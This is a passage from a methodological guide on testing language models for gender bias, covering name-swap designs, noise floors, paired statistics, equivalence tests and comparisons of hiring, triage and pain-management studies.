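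Vohra and Ravikiran tested this with a control. In some ranking tasks, they gave the models the same application under four names of different races. In others, the four names were of the same race and gender, and each application had a different hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied all four applicants every time in both versions. Ties are therefore not specific to race, and models may give them whenever applications are equally strong. When the applications differed in quality, the models never tied all four.

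In a separate conversation, the researchers showed each model its own prompt and asked what the request had been for, once with a list of possible purposes and once as an open question.

| What the prompt contained | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described a fairness or bias test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
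| Applications of differing quality, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Applications of differing quality, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The list produced many false alarms. In the bottom row, where neither race nor gender varied, the models still chose "fairness test" 74 percent of the time. The open question is a better guide, though it may miss suspicions that a model doesn't mention. In their answers to it, the models nearly always described identical applications as a test, but almost never did so when the applications differed in quality. They never described a prompt with a single application as a fairness test.

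These prompts varied race, not gender, so the exact rates may not apply to a gender experiment. The design problem still applies, because a woman and a man with word-for-word identical CVs look just as contrived. If the model rates them as tied, the researcher learns that it treats them equally in an obvious comparison, but not how it would treat them in an ordinary one.

### Comparing free-text replies

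An experiment that records only a number from each reply can miss most of the reply's content. For example, a model might recommend the same salary, $120,000, to both the woman and the man, but advise him to open with confidence and warn her not to seem demanding.

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study by OpenAI, used a second language model as a judge. For the salary question, the method would work as follows:

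1. Send the same request twice, once from a user with a woman's name and once from a user with a man's.
2. Show the judge both replies, labelled as answers to group A and group B, without revealing which group is which.
3. Ask whether the difference would reflect a harmful stereotype if group A were women and group B men, if it were the other way round, or in neither case.
4. Repeat with the replies in the opposite order, because a judge can also favour whatever comes first.
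5. Subtract the share of pairs in which the stereotype runs opposite to the real genders from the share in which it matches them.

The subtraction removes stereotypes that arise by chance. Two replies to the same prompt often differ even when the name is the same, and some of those differences will happen to look stereotyped. If names have no effect, such accidents should match the real genders as often as they contradict them. In an invented example with 1,000 pairs, the judge finds 30 matching stereotypes and 18 reversed ones. The net rate is

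(30 − 18) / 1,000 = 1.2 percent,

and not the 4.8 percent that counting every apparent stereotype would give.

The researchers checked the judge's decisions against people's. A judge that is biased, or that applies an odd definition of a stereotype, would distort every comparison. Rickman had to drop a sentiment scorer for a similar reason. Replies that greet the user by name would also reveal the group, so a researcher should replace names and gender words with neutral placeholders before passing the replies to the judge.

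A net stereotype rate leaves out differences that are neither stereotyped nor harmful, and it can hide opposing effects in different tasks. The OpenAI study therefore also reported results by task. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, says the study covered 66 tasks in nine domains and used three measures of fairness. It also notes that the study was mostly in English, treated gender as binary and relied on names, although other information about a user probably affects the replies too.

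OpenAI still uses a version of this test. The 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety testing, describes more than 600 conversations in which the user gives a name such as Ashley or Brian and then makes a request, such as asking for a fairytale. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o mini. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias users would encounter. This estimate assumes the factor of ten also holds for newer models, which might show bias on different prompts.

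*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) automates the search for prompts that reveal bias. Its method repeatedly rewrites open-ended questions, moving towards subjects where bias appears more often, such as parental care when testing for sex bias. This is a good way to find tasks worth testing. But the search selects questions partly by chance, since random variation can make a gap look larger than it is. The researcher should run the chosen questions again and estimate the gap from the new answers alone. Even then, the estimate will not measure the gap in typical use.

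### Setting up the comparison

**By default, each conversation should contain only one persona.** This is realistic, because a person asking for salary advice normally asks alone. It also prevents errors caused by the order in which personas are listed, and the model can't adjust its answer for one persona to match its answer for another. The model may still recognize that it is being tested, particularly if the user states a gender for no apparent reason. The researcher can check for this by showing the model the prompt in a separate conversation and asking an open question about the prompt's purpose.

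**An experiment that shows two people together should swap both their order and their profiles.** Side-by-side comparisons make sense when the real system compares people, as in shortlisting. In an invented example, a hiring manager asks what to offer two engineers, one with profile A and one with the weaker profile B. The model offers $2,000 less to a woman, $8,000 more for profile A and $1,000 more to whoever comes first.

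| Listed first | Listed second | Woman's offer minus man's |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, profile A | Man, profile B | −$2,000 + $8,000 + $1,000 = +$7,000 |
| Man, profile A | Woman, profile B | −$2,000 − $8,000 − $1,000 = −$11,000 |
| Woman, profile B | Man, profile A | −$2,000 − $8,000 + $1,000 = −$9,000 |
| Man, profile B | Woman, profile A | −$2,000 + $8,000 − $1,000 = +$5,000 |

The average of all four is −$2,000, which is the true effect of gender. Reversing only the order does not remove the effect of the profiles. If the woman always has profile A, the two orders give +$7,000 and +$5,000, and their average of +$6,000 reflects her stronger profile more than her gender. Lukk used all four arrangements in the disguised gender prompts. The calculation assumes that the three effects add up, which may not be true if, for example, gender matters only when the profiles are close.

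**Profiles that differ in quality disguise the test.** The differences should be realistic, such as four years' experience versus seven, and small enough that gender could still affect the result. If one engineer is far better qualified, the model will choose that person regardless of the names, and the comparison won't show whether gender has an effect.

When the comparison is disguised, women and men must appear with the same profiles equally often. In a side experiment on the wording of the instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications than White names. Under one wording, the Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower. When the researchers compared the effect of the wording on the same applications, the difference was only 0.01 standard deviations. In a gender experiment, researchers could catch the same mistake before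 sending any prompts by counting how often each profile appears under a woman's name and under a man's.

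## Telling a gender difference from random variation

A model's answers vary between runs, so the woman and the man may get different answers even if gender has no effect. Before attributing a difference to the gender cue, the researcher has to measure how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and check whether the differences between women and men are larger or more consistent than this variation.

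### How often a model changes its own answer

For a yes-or-no decision, the noise floor is the share of pairs of identical runs that produce different decisions. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it for a clinical *agent*, a language model that works through a case in several steps. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times and recorded six decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs form 45 pairs, which gives 4,320 comparisons (16 × 6 × 45). The agent's decisions differed in 374 of them, or 8.7 percent.

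The rate was 2.2 percent for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, so some of the changes may reflect a vague question. All the disagreement came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, and neither a model's vendor nor its published size predicted its floor. A researcher therefore can't use a floor measured in another study. Measuring it on a handful of cases is also risky. An earlier attempt by Bellibatlu and colleagues with only four cases gave 13.6 percent.

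Setting the *temperature* to zero makes a model choose the most probable next word every time, which reduces the noise but may not remove it. This eliminated disagreement among a model's answers for three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer. For a model they reached through a commercial service, answers still disagreed in 2.3 percent of comparisons.

Setting the temperature to zero can also exaggerate a gap. If the model's probability of answering "yes" is 51 percent for the man and 49 percent for the woman, it will always say yes to him and no to her. The test should use the temperature that real users encounter.

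### Gender swaps in emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026) report much higher rates of change after a gender swap in *EQUITRIAGE*. They took 9,346 descriptions of emergency patients, based on hospital records, and made a second version of each with the other gender and a new first name. Five models rated the urgency of every version from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The rating changed in 9.9 percent of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.8 percent for Nemotron 3 Super, and the other three models fell in between.

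The 8.7 percent floor is a poor comparison for these figures because it comes from a different model, different cases and yes-or-no decisions. Young and Matthews measured a floor for only one of their five models, Gemini 3 Flash. They sent it 500 descriptions twice, and the ratings differed in two of the 499 valid pairs (0.4 percent), though they used a different online service from the one in the main experiment. For the other four models, they relied on a 5 percent threshold they had set in advance.

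Another part of their experiment helps fill this gap. To test whether hiding a patient's identity reduced bias, they removed the name, age and gender from both versions and made the pronouns neutral. As described, this made the two prompts in a pair identical, so any difference between their ratings should be noise. The table compares these "blind" pairs with the gender swaps. A change is "against women" if the model rated the woman less urgent than the man.

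| Model | Rating changed, gender swap | Rating changed, blind pair | Changes against women per change against men, gender swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The blind rate is only an approximate baseline for random variation, because removing the age also makes the case harder to judge. Still, Nemotron changed its rating more often between identical prompts than between prompts that differed only in gender, so its 43.8 percent rate for the latter is not evidence on its own that it responds to gender.

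The direction of rating changes can reveal a gender difference that their frequency does not. DeepSeek's rating changed about as often in blind pairs as after a gender swap, but the changes after a swap went against women 2.15 times as often as against men, while those in blind pairs were evenly divided. The 12.0 percent of ratings that changed after a swap therefore splits into 8.2 percent against women and 3.8 percent against men, a net difference of 4.4 percentage points. Nemotron's ratings changed almost four times as often, but the same calculation gives a net difference of 1.8 points in women's favour.

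### Why a real effect can hide in the change rate

Bellibatlu and colleagues derive a formula that explains how this can happen. Suppose that, for one profile, the model answers "yes" to the woman with probability p_F and to the man with probability p_M. The noise floor for each is the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree:

f_F = 2p_F(1 − p_F) and f_M = 2p_M(1 − p_M).

The chance that the woman's answer differs from the man's is then

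d = (f_F + f_M) / 2 + (p_F − p_M)².

Swapping gender raises the rate at which answers change by only the square of the difference in yes rates, so a small effect is hard to see in that rate. Suppose a model answers yes to "Should I request $120,000?" for 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women with the same profile. Two runs with the same gender disagree 48 percent of the time for men and 50 percent for women, which gives an average floor of 49 percent. Swapping gender changes the answer 50 percent of the time, only one point above that floor, even though women are ten points less likely to get a yes.

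Comparing the change rate with the floor for men alone can be even more misleading. If the model answered yes to 70 percent of women instead, swapping the gender would change the answer 46 percent of the time, below the men's floor of 48 percent. A change rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence of equal treatment.

Counting each direction separately avoids the problem. If men get a yes 60 percent of the time and women 50 percent, 1,000 profiles would produce about 300 pairs in which only the man gets a yes and 200 in which only the woman does. The difference of 100 pairs is 10 percent of the profiles, which matches the ten-point gap. *McNemar's test* checks whether such a split is more uneven than chance would produce, and it needs only one run per prompt. For salaries, the signed difference Δᵢ also avoids the problem, because noise raises it as often as it lowers it.

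### Pairing and repeating the prompts

The rest of the analysis uses an invented experiment as an example. It has 50 profiles of software engineers, each with one prompt for a woman and one for a man, and eight runs of every prompt.

The first step is to pair the answers by profile, so that differences in pay between junior and senior jobs cancel out. Some services accept a *random seed*, a number that fixes the model's random choices. If both prompts in a pair use the same seed, some of the random variation may cancel out too.

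In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested how well using the same random seed for both patients reduces random variation. They asked models to rate patients' pain, comparing a White man with patients of other races or the other gender. With race and gender stated, Ministral 3 gave the two patients different ratings in 50.4 percent of pairs with different seeds and 10.1 percent of pairs with the same seed. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 11.3 and 13.0 percent, so sharing a seed did not help. Some services don't accept a seed.

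Shared seeds can also make a comparison with the noise floor unfair, since the floor comes from runs with different seeds. Gemma 3's decision about strong opioids changed in 17.9 percent of reruns but only 5.7 percent of identity swaps with a shared seed. With different seeds, it changed in 19.3 percent of swaps, slightly above the floor. The researcher should use different seeds for both reruns and swaps when comparing them, and shared seeds only for estimating the gap.

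Repeating each prompt reduces the remaining noise. Hosted models can change without notice, so it is best to mix the women's and men's prompts in random order rather than run one set first.

### Averaging within each profile

The eight runs of a prompt are not eight separate applicants. The researcher should average them first, which leaves one difference per profile and 50 differences in total. The standard deviation of these differences, s, has two sources. If the gap truly varies between profiles with a standard deviation of τ, and a single answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, then r runs of each prompt give

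s² = τ² + 2σ²/r.

In the invented experiment, τ is $3,200, σ is $4,800 and r is 8, so s is $4,000. The *standard error*, which measures the uncertainty in the average gap, is s divided by the square root of the number of profiles:

$4,000 / √50 ≈ $566.

Doubling the number of runs per profile to 16 would reduce the standard error to $512, while doubling the number of profiles to 100 would reduce it to $400 with the same total number of runs. Adding profiles is usually better because more runs can't remove the variation between profiles.

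Treating all 400 pairs of runs as independent would give a standard error of only $375. If the average gap were −$900, this mistake would make a non-significant result (p ≈ 0.12) look significant (p ≈ 0.02).

Young and Matthews' pain study shows how much the number of cases limits a test. Their *sign-flip test* assumes that, if identity has no effect, each case's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test reverses the signs in many combinations and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Six cases have only 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, however many times the model answers. Young and Matthews made seven comparisons in each setting, and 0.031 is too large to be significant after correction for that many.

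### Names are a sample too

A result from one woman's name and one man's name applies only to those names. The pain study used two names for each group, and Gemma 3 appeared to rate the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. On a scale from 0 to 10, the other groups averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the study could have reported a pattern across seven groups that depended on one name. The differences are small and the study did not test them formally, so they illustrate the risk of using one name but don't prove that the name had an effect.

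The choice of names adds uncertainty to the average gap. Suppose the gap varies between pairs of names with a standard deviation of $1,500. With five pairs, this variation alone contributes a standard error of $1,500/√5, or about $670, and adding profiles doesn't reduce it. The simplest solution is to give each of the 50 profiles its own pair of names, chosen with the matching steps described earlier. The ordinary standard error of the profile differences then accounts for variation across both profiles and names.

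### Placebo pairs and planted differences

A rerun shows how much answers vary when nothing changes, but a gender swap usually changes the name as well. A placebo pair, which changes the name but not the gender, measures the effect of that extra change. In the triage study, Young and Matthews replaced some patients' names with others of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. DeepSeek changed its rating in 9.9 percent of these pairs, compared with 12.0 percent when both name and gender changed. Most of the changes after a gender swap could therefore have occurred without one. But the placebo changes raised and lowered ratings about equally, so they can't explain why the gender swaps disadvantaged women.

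For Gemini 3 Flash, the placebo rate was 18.5 percent, higher than the 11.7 percent for the full gender swap, probably because the placebo prompts went through a different service from the original ones. Placebo pairs are useful only if they use the same service, settings and dates as the gender pairs.

In the salary experiment, the researcher can run every profile with two women's names and calculate the average difference in salary between them. The researcher can then repeatedly randomize which name counts as first for each profile, to see how large an average difference can arise from names and noise. A gender gap well outside that range is hard to explain by names or noise.

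A *planted difference* tests for the opposite error, missing a real gap. For *AgentFairBench*, a test of bias in hiring, lending and triage decisions, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated model that subtracts 25 points from the score of anyone with a Black woman's name. Their program had to detect that gap and report exactly zero for a second simulated model that ignored names. Vohra and Ravikiran also used planted differences.

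Even a fairly poor analysis would find a 25-point gap, so the researcher should also plant smaller differences that would still matter. For the salary experiment, the researcher can take the 50 observed differences, reverse their signs at random to remove any real gap, and subtract $1,600 from each. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often the analysis finds a gap of that size. This tests only the calculations, not whether the model detected the gender cue.

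### Correcting for many comparisons

Even if gender has no effect in any of 20 jobs, a researcher who tests each job separately at the usual 5 percent threshold has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). Researchers commonly correct for this.

The *Holm correction* limits the chance of even one false finding. It orders the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/20, and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. It suits a broad search for jobs to investigate further, while Holm is better when even one false finding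 would be a serious problem.

Choosing one main comparison before seeing the data, such as the average gap across all jobs, avoids most of the problem. Results close to the threshold still deserve caution. While Young and Matthews were collecting their pain data, one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044, although the underlying answers had not changed, because their program estimated p-values from random combinations of signs and had drawn a new set. They then increased the number of combinations from 10,000 to 200,000 and had the program reuse the same set each time it ran a given comparison.

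### What an average gap of −$900 means

Suppose that in the invented experiment the model recommends $900 less to women on average (D = −$900), and the 50 profile differences have a standard deviation of $4,000. The standard error is then about $566.

The *smallest detectable difference* is the true gap that the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of finding. For a test at the 5 percent level, it is 2.80 times the standard error:

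2.80 × $566 ≈ $1,580.

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance. This experiment would often miss a true gap of $900.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −$2,040 to +$240. It includes zero, so the experiment has not shown that the model recommends less to women. But it has not shown equal treatment either, because the interval also includes gaps of more than $1,000.

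To support a claim of equal treatment, the researcher needs an *equivalence test*. Before the experiment, the researcher sets a margin, which is the range of gaps too small to matter. Two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level, then check whether the data rule out a gap below the margin's lower end and a gap above its upper end. This is the same as checking whether the 90 percent interval lies entirely inside the margin. Here that interval runs from about −$1,850 to +$50.

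| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model recommends less to women | No | The 95% interval includes zero |
| Any average gap is smaller than $2,000 | Yes | The 90% interval lies within ±$2,000 |
| Any average gap is smaller than $1,000 | No | The 90% interval extends to −$1,850 |
| The model has no gender bias | No | The data allow a gap of more than $1,000, and an average can hide opposite gaps in different jobs |

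The second claim is valid only if the researcher chose the $2,000 margin in advance, because a margin chosen after seeing the interval can always be made wide enough to support the claim. Whether $2,000 is small enough to ignore is a separate judgement, and someone who negotiates a salary every few years might reasonably say it is not.

With the same variation between profiles, a larger experiment with about 155 profiles would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of $900. If the true gap were zero, about 137 profiles would give an 80 percent chance of showing that the gap is within $1,000 of zero.

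### A null result from 17 models

Young and Matthews' pain study applied most of these steps to real models. It described each patient under eight identities (four races by two genders), sometimes with explicit labels and sometimes with names. The study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some of which differed only in whether the model reasoned at length before answering. All 24 configurations assessed six cases that the researchers drafted with a language model's help, and 17 also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on opioid treatment.

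The researchers compared each of the other seven identities with a White man in the same case, which produced 1,386 comparisons. Before correction, 25 had p-values below 0.05. None remained significant when the researchers controlled the false discovery rate across the whole study. But six remained significant after a Holm correction within their own configuration, and in all six the model gave Black patients higher pain ratings, or offered them opioids more often, than White men.

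In each set of seven comparisons, only the one between White women and White men changed gender alone. These made up 198 of the 1,386 comparisons, and none was among the six that remained significant after the Holm correction. Young and Matthews also calculated the difference between women and men within each race and averaged it over the four races. For pain severity, these differences had no consistent sign, whether the prompt used labels or names. Young and Matthews had made no prediction about gender and describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

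The evidence of equal treatment is strongest for the pain ratings. All 574 severity differences were equivalent to zero within one point. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The quarter-point result is more persuasive because the researchers set the one-point margin at half of a clinically important change and call that margin generous.

Some of this stability is only weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Llama 3.2 3B's rating for each of the six drafted cases stayed the same across patients and seeds. These ratings would pass any equivalence test, but they could hardly have revealed a bias.

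A gender gap is harder to rule out in the opioid decisions. The table shows, for each of two margins, how many of the 238 differences on the clinician's cases were equivalent to zero.

| Decision | Within ±10 percentage points | Within ±5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an opioid | 229 | 170 |
| Recommend the high dose | 222 | 118 |

Ten points is a wide margin here. In one emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45 percent of women with acute abdominal pain received an opioid, compared with 56 percent of men. A model could have a gap almost as large as that 11-point difference and still be within the margin. In nine of the 17 configurations, the model offered an opioid to at least 95 percent of White men, so any other group's rate could be at most five points higher.

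The researchers also compared how often the answer changed when they swapped the identity with how often it changed on a rerun (the noise floor). On the clinician's cases, the rate was higher for swaps by a median of only half a percentage point, and by 4.2 points at most. This supports the equivalence tests but could not replace them, because the change rate is insensitive to small effects.

### Comparing more than two groups

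An experiment with several groups can show an apparent bias even when none exists, because the highest and lowest of several random numbers tend to be further apart than two random numbers are. Two rolls of a die differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six rolls differ by 4.1.

Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*. They scored the same application under names from six groups (Black, Hispanic and White women and men), then divided the spread between the highest and lowest scores by the average difference between two identical runs. They took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias. But with normally distributed noise, six groups would give a ratio of about 2.25 even if the names had no effect.

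| Number of groups | Expected spread, relative to the difference between two runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 2.52 |

Adding a non-binary persona to a salary experiment increases the spread expected from random variation alone. If two identical runs differ by $3,000 on average, single runs for a woman, a man and a non-binary person will have an average gap of $4,500 between the highest and lowest salaries, even if gender has no effect. The researcher should compare the gap among the three personas with the gap among three identical runs.

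In the final version of their study, Morla and colleagues compared six groups with six samples of the model's random variation. Of 40 combinations of model, field and prompt format, 32 had exceeded the uncorrected noise floor, but only 10 exceeded the corrected one. Most of those 10 came from a model whose answers were almost identical between runs, so its noise floor was close to zero and the ratio of the group difference to that floor meant little.

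A second test shuffles the group labels within each application many times. If names have no effect, the real labels should give a result similar to those from the shuffled labels. Shuffling can't change the highest or lowest score for an application, so the test compares each group's average score across applications instead. This makes the test sensitive to a small difference that always favours the same group.

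After correction, four of 34 combinations were significant, all in hiring. In all four, white men's names had the lowest average, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group, but none had a spread clearly above the noise floor. A significant result on this test means that at least one group differs from another, but it doesn't identify which groups differ. Morla and colleagues also used only five names per group, too few to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the particular names.

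To estimate a gender gap from a study with several groups, the researcher should subtract the man's score from the woman's within each race and average the differences. The result is signed and doesn't grow with the number of groups.

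## Deciding whether a measured difference shows gender bias

Suppose that in the salary experiment the model recommends $2,000 less to women on average, and the confidence interval excludes zero. The conclusion "the model is biased against women" combines four statements that need different evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The answers differ by cue | Many profiles, repeated runs and a gap larger than the noise |
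| 2. They differ because of the gender the model infers | Agreement between different kinds of cue, matched names, placebo pairs and a check of what else the model infers |
| 3. The difference is unjustified | A standard for the right answer, chosen before the results are in |
| 4. The difference would occur in use | The deployed model with its usual instructions, prompts like those of real users, and knowledge of what people do with the answers |

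A study can support the fourth statement without supporting the second. If a company's chatbot recommends less to users called Emily than to users called Michael, the users called Emily lose money whether the model responds to their gender or to how young the name sounds. The company has a problem either way, but it needs evidence for the second statement before it can call the problem gender bias.

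The third statement depends on a value judgement as well as evidence. Someone could defend the $2,000 gap as good advice by arguing that employers react worse to a woman who asks for a high salary, so a lower request might leave her better off. This defence needs evidence that employers in this field react that way and that $2,000 is about the right adjustment. Even then, a woman who followed the advice could earn less than a man for the same work. The researcher has to say whether the standard is equal advice or the most effective advice for each person.

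It is sometimes unclear whether a difference matters. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5.0 draft letters for applicants to surgical training, using 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in name and pronouns. They compared the letters on 32 measures of language and found small differences in word use. It is unknown whether these differences would affect anyone's decision about an applicant, so the result supports the first statement but not the third.

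### When the right answer differs by sex

In medicine, identical advice from a model to a man and a woman can be wrong for one of them. By a common standard, a haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre counts as anaemia in a man but not in a woman who isn't pregnant. Sudden lower abdominal pain in a 30-year-old woman can be a sign of ectopic pregnancy, an emergency that a man of the same age can't have.

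For such questions, the researcher should compare each answer with the correct answer for that patient. Let C(F) and C(M) be the correct answers for the woman and the man. The difference between the model's two errors is

[Y(F) − C(F)] − [Y(M) − C(M)] = D − [C(F) − C(M)].

The formula subtracts the difference between the correct answers from D, the difference between the model's answers, so it equals D when the correct answers are the same. In an invented triage case, where 1 is most urgent and 5 is least, the correct ratings are 2 for the woman and 3 for the man, but the model rates both 3. D is zero, but the formula gives 0 − (2 − 3) = 1 because the model rated the woman one level less urgent than it should have. An experiment that looked only for differences between the model's ratings would miss this error.

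A simpler approach is to have two clinicians select the questions. They can read the woman's and the man's version of each question, without seeing the model's answers, and independently judge whether the correct answer should differ. The main test then uses only the questions where both clinicians say the answer should be the same. As in Rickman's study of care records, this leaves out some of the cases where gender matters most. The rejected questions can form a second test, with a separate correct answer for each sex. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of persona experiments, likewise recommends measures that suit the field, such as clinical accuracy in healthcare.

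### Five hiring experiments with conflicting results

Hiring is a useful test of the four statements because researchers have studied it often and reached opposite conclusions. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher than men. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, concluded that most of the models they tested favoured men. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, reported that the direction of the gap had reversed between older and newer models. The table compares these studies with two from earlier sections, and a positive gap means that the model favoured women.

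| Study | Cue | Profiles | Answer | Models | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Full name | About 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs | Score from 0 to 100 | GPT-3.5 | +0.45 points |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Name, pronouns and title | 801 real applications for teaching posts | Rating from 1 to 5 | Eight, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral | Moderately positive, up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations |
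| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" | None, only 332,044 Indian job advertisements | Choice between the two | Six small open models | Woman chosen in 1 to 87 percent of cases |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name and pronouns | Up to 120 real IT résumés | Interview, yes or no | Seven | −0.3 to +3.8 percentage points in simple prompts, +0.3 to +6.8 with details about Meta |
| Gao and colleagues | Full name | Invented profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings | Callback, yes or no | Thirteen | −1.9 to +5.8 percentage points |

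An and colleagues gave each résumé a random name and work history, relying on the large sample rather than matched pairs to balance the histories. GPT-3.5 scored women higher on average, but the gap was 0.22 points among White candidates and 0.68 among Black candidates, partly because the model also scored Black men 0.30 points below White men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary of the published version, reports that four more models also scored women higher.

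With a pass mark of 80, which about 35 percent of candidates reached, White women were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass than White men. The VoxDev summary also estimates that gaps of this kind could affect about 820,000 White women in the United States. That estimate would hold only if employers widely adopted such scores and based decisions on a similar pass mark, so it is much weaker evidence for the fourth statement than the experiment is for the first.

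Gaebler and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the second statement. They asked the models to identify each applicant's gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended gender more than 90 percent of the time. The exceptions came mainly from weaker models that refused or gave unusable answers. Women kept their advantage when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts or told GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidance. These checks show that the cue conveyed gender and that the result did not depend on one prompt, but they can't rule out that the cue conveyed something else too.

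### What listing order did to one result

The experiment by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi differs most from the others because the prompt said only that the two applicants were equally qualified and that one was "Mr. X" and the other "Ms. X". A model that followed the instruction to choose could base its choice only on gender and listing order. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then reversed the order as a check, and the last column below averages the two results.

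| Model | Woman chosen, original order | Woman chosen, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Ministral nearly always chose the same position in the list, so it appears by far the most biased against women in the original order but shows almost no preference for either gender when its results are averaged across orders. Of the other five models, two favoured men and three favoured women. These results therefore do not show that most models favour men, although Qwen's preference for men is strong and hardly depends on the order.

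The evidence is better for a second finding, about which jobs went to women. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose the woman half the time. Five of the six models, all but Llama 3, then chose women for jobs that paid less on average.

Order also had a larger effect than gender in Rozado's comparisons of full CVs. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects in language models, generally found the same, and found that models preferred particular names. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons, or 64 percent. Both are men's names, so a preference of that size between one woman's name and one man's would be weak evidence of gender bias.

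### Design or model generation?

Gao and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the conflicting results. In their experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.9 percentage points. Of the twelve models from 2024 or later, ten favoured women by a statistically significant margin and two showed no clear gap. One of those ten results is no longer significant after correction for the number of models. Perhaps older models reproduced the bias in their training text, and later training reversed it.

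Their own comparison shows that models differ. With the same prompts and profiles, the gap was −1.9 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, +1.9 for GPT-4o mini and −0.1 for GPT-5.4 mini. But a single model from 2023 can't represent a generation, and other studies contradict the pattern. An et al. and Gaebler et al. both found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. Gaebler et al. found the same tendency across models that included Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, also from 2023.

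OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which might explain part of the disagreement about that model. Version differences can't explain every such disagreement, because Geiger and colleagues describe two résumé studies of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither.

Llama 3.1 8B also gave different results in two studies. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's study, it chose the man about 59 percent of the time. In Gao and colleagues' study, it answered yes slightly more often for women than for men, by 0.8 points. The studies differed in the country, the cue, the information about applicants and the form of the answer, any of which could explain the different results.

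Design can also change the size of a gap within one study. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by 1.1 points with the simple prompt and by 4.9 points when the prompt included details about Meta as the employer. The model and the kind of résumé were the same, so a difference of a few points between studies could come from their designs rather than from newer models.

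In four of the five studies, newer models that assess one applicant at a time tend to favour women. The cause is less certain. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suspect the later stage of training that is meant to correct bias, and Gao and colleagues suggest something similar. Comparing the same model before and after that stage, as Wang, Shen and Thaler did for ten models, tests this much better than comparing models by release date, because newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways.

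### How large is a hiring gap?

Percentage points can also misrepresent how serious a gap is. Under the *four-fifths rule*, American regulators are particularly concerned when one group's selection rate is 80 percent or less of another's. Gaebler and colleagues apply this rule to real applicants, but the same ratio is useful for matched pairs.

| Model and setting | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
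|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gao and colleagues | About 92% | About 90% | 98% |
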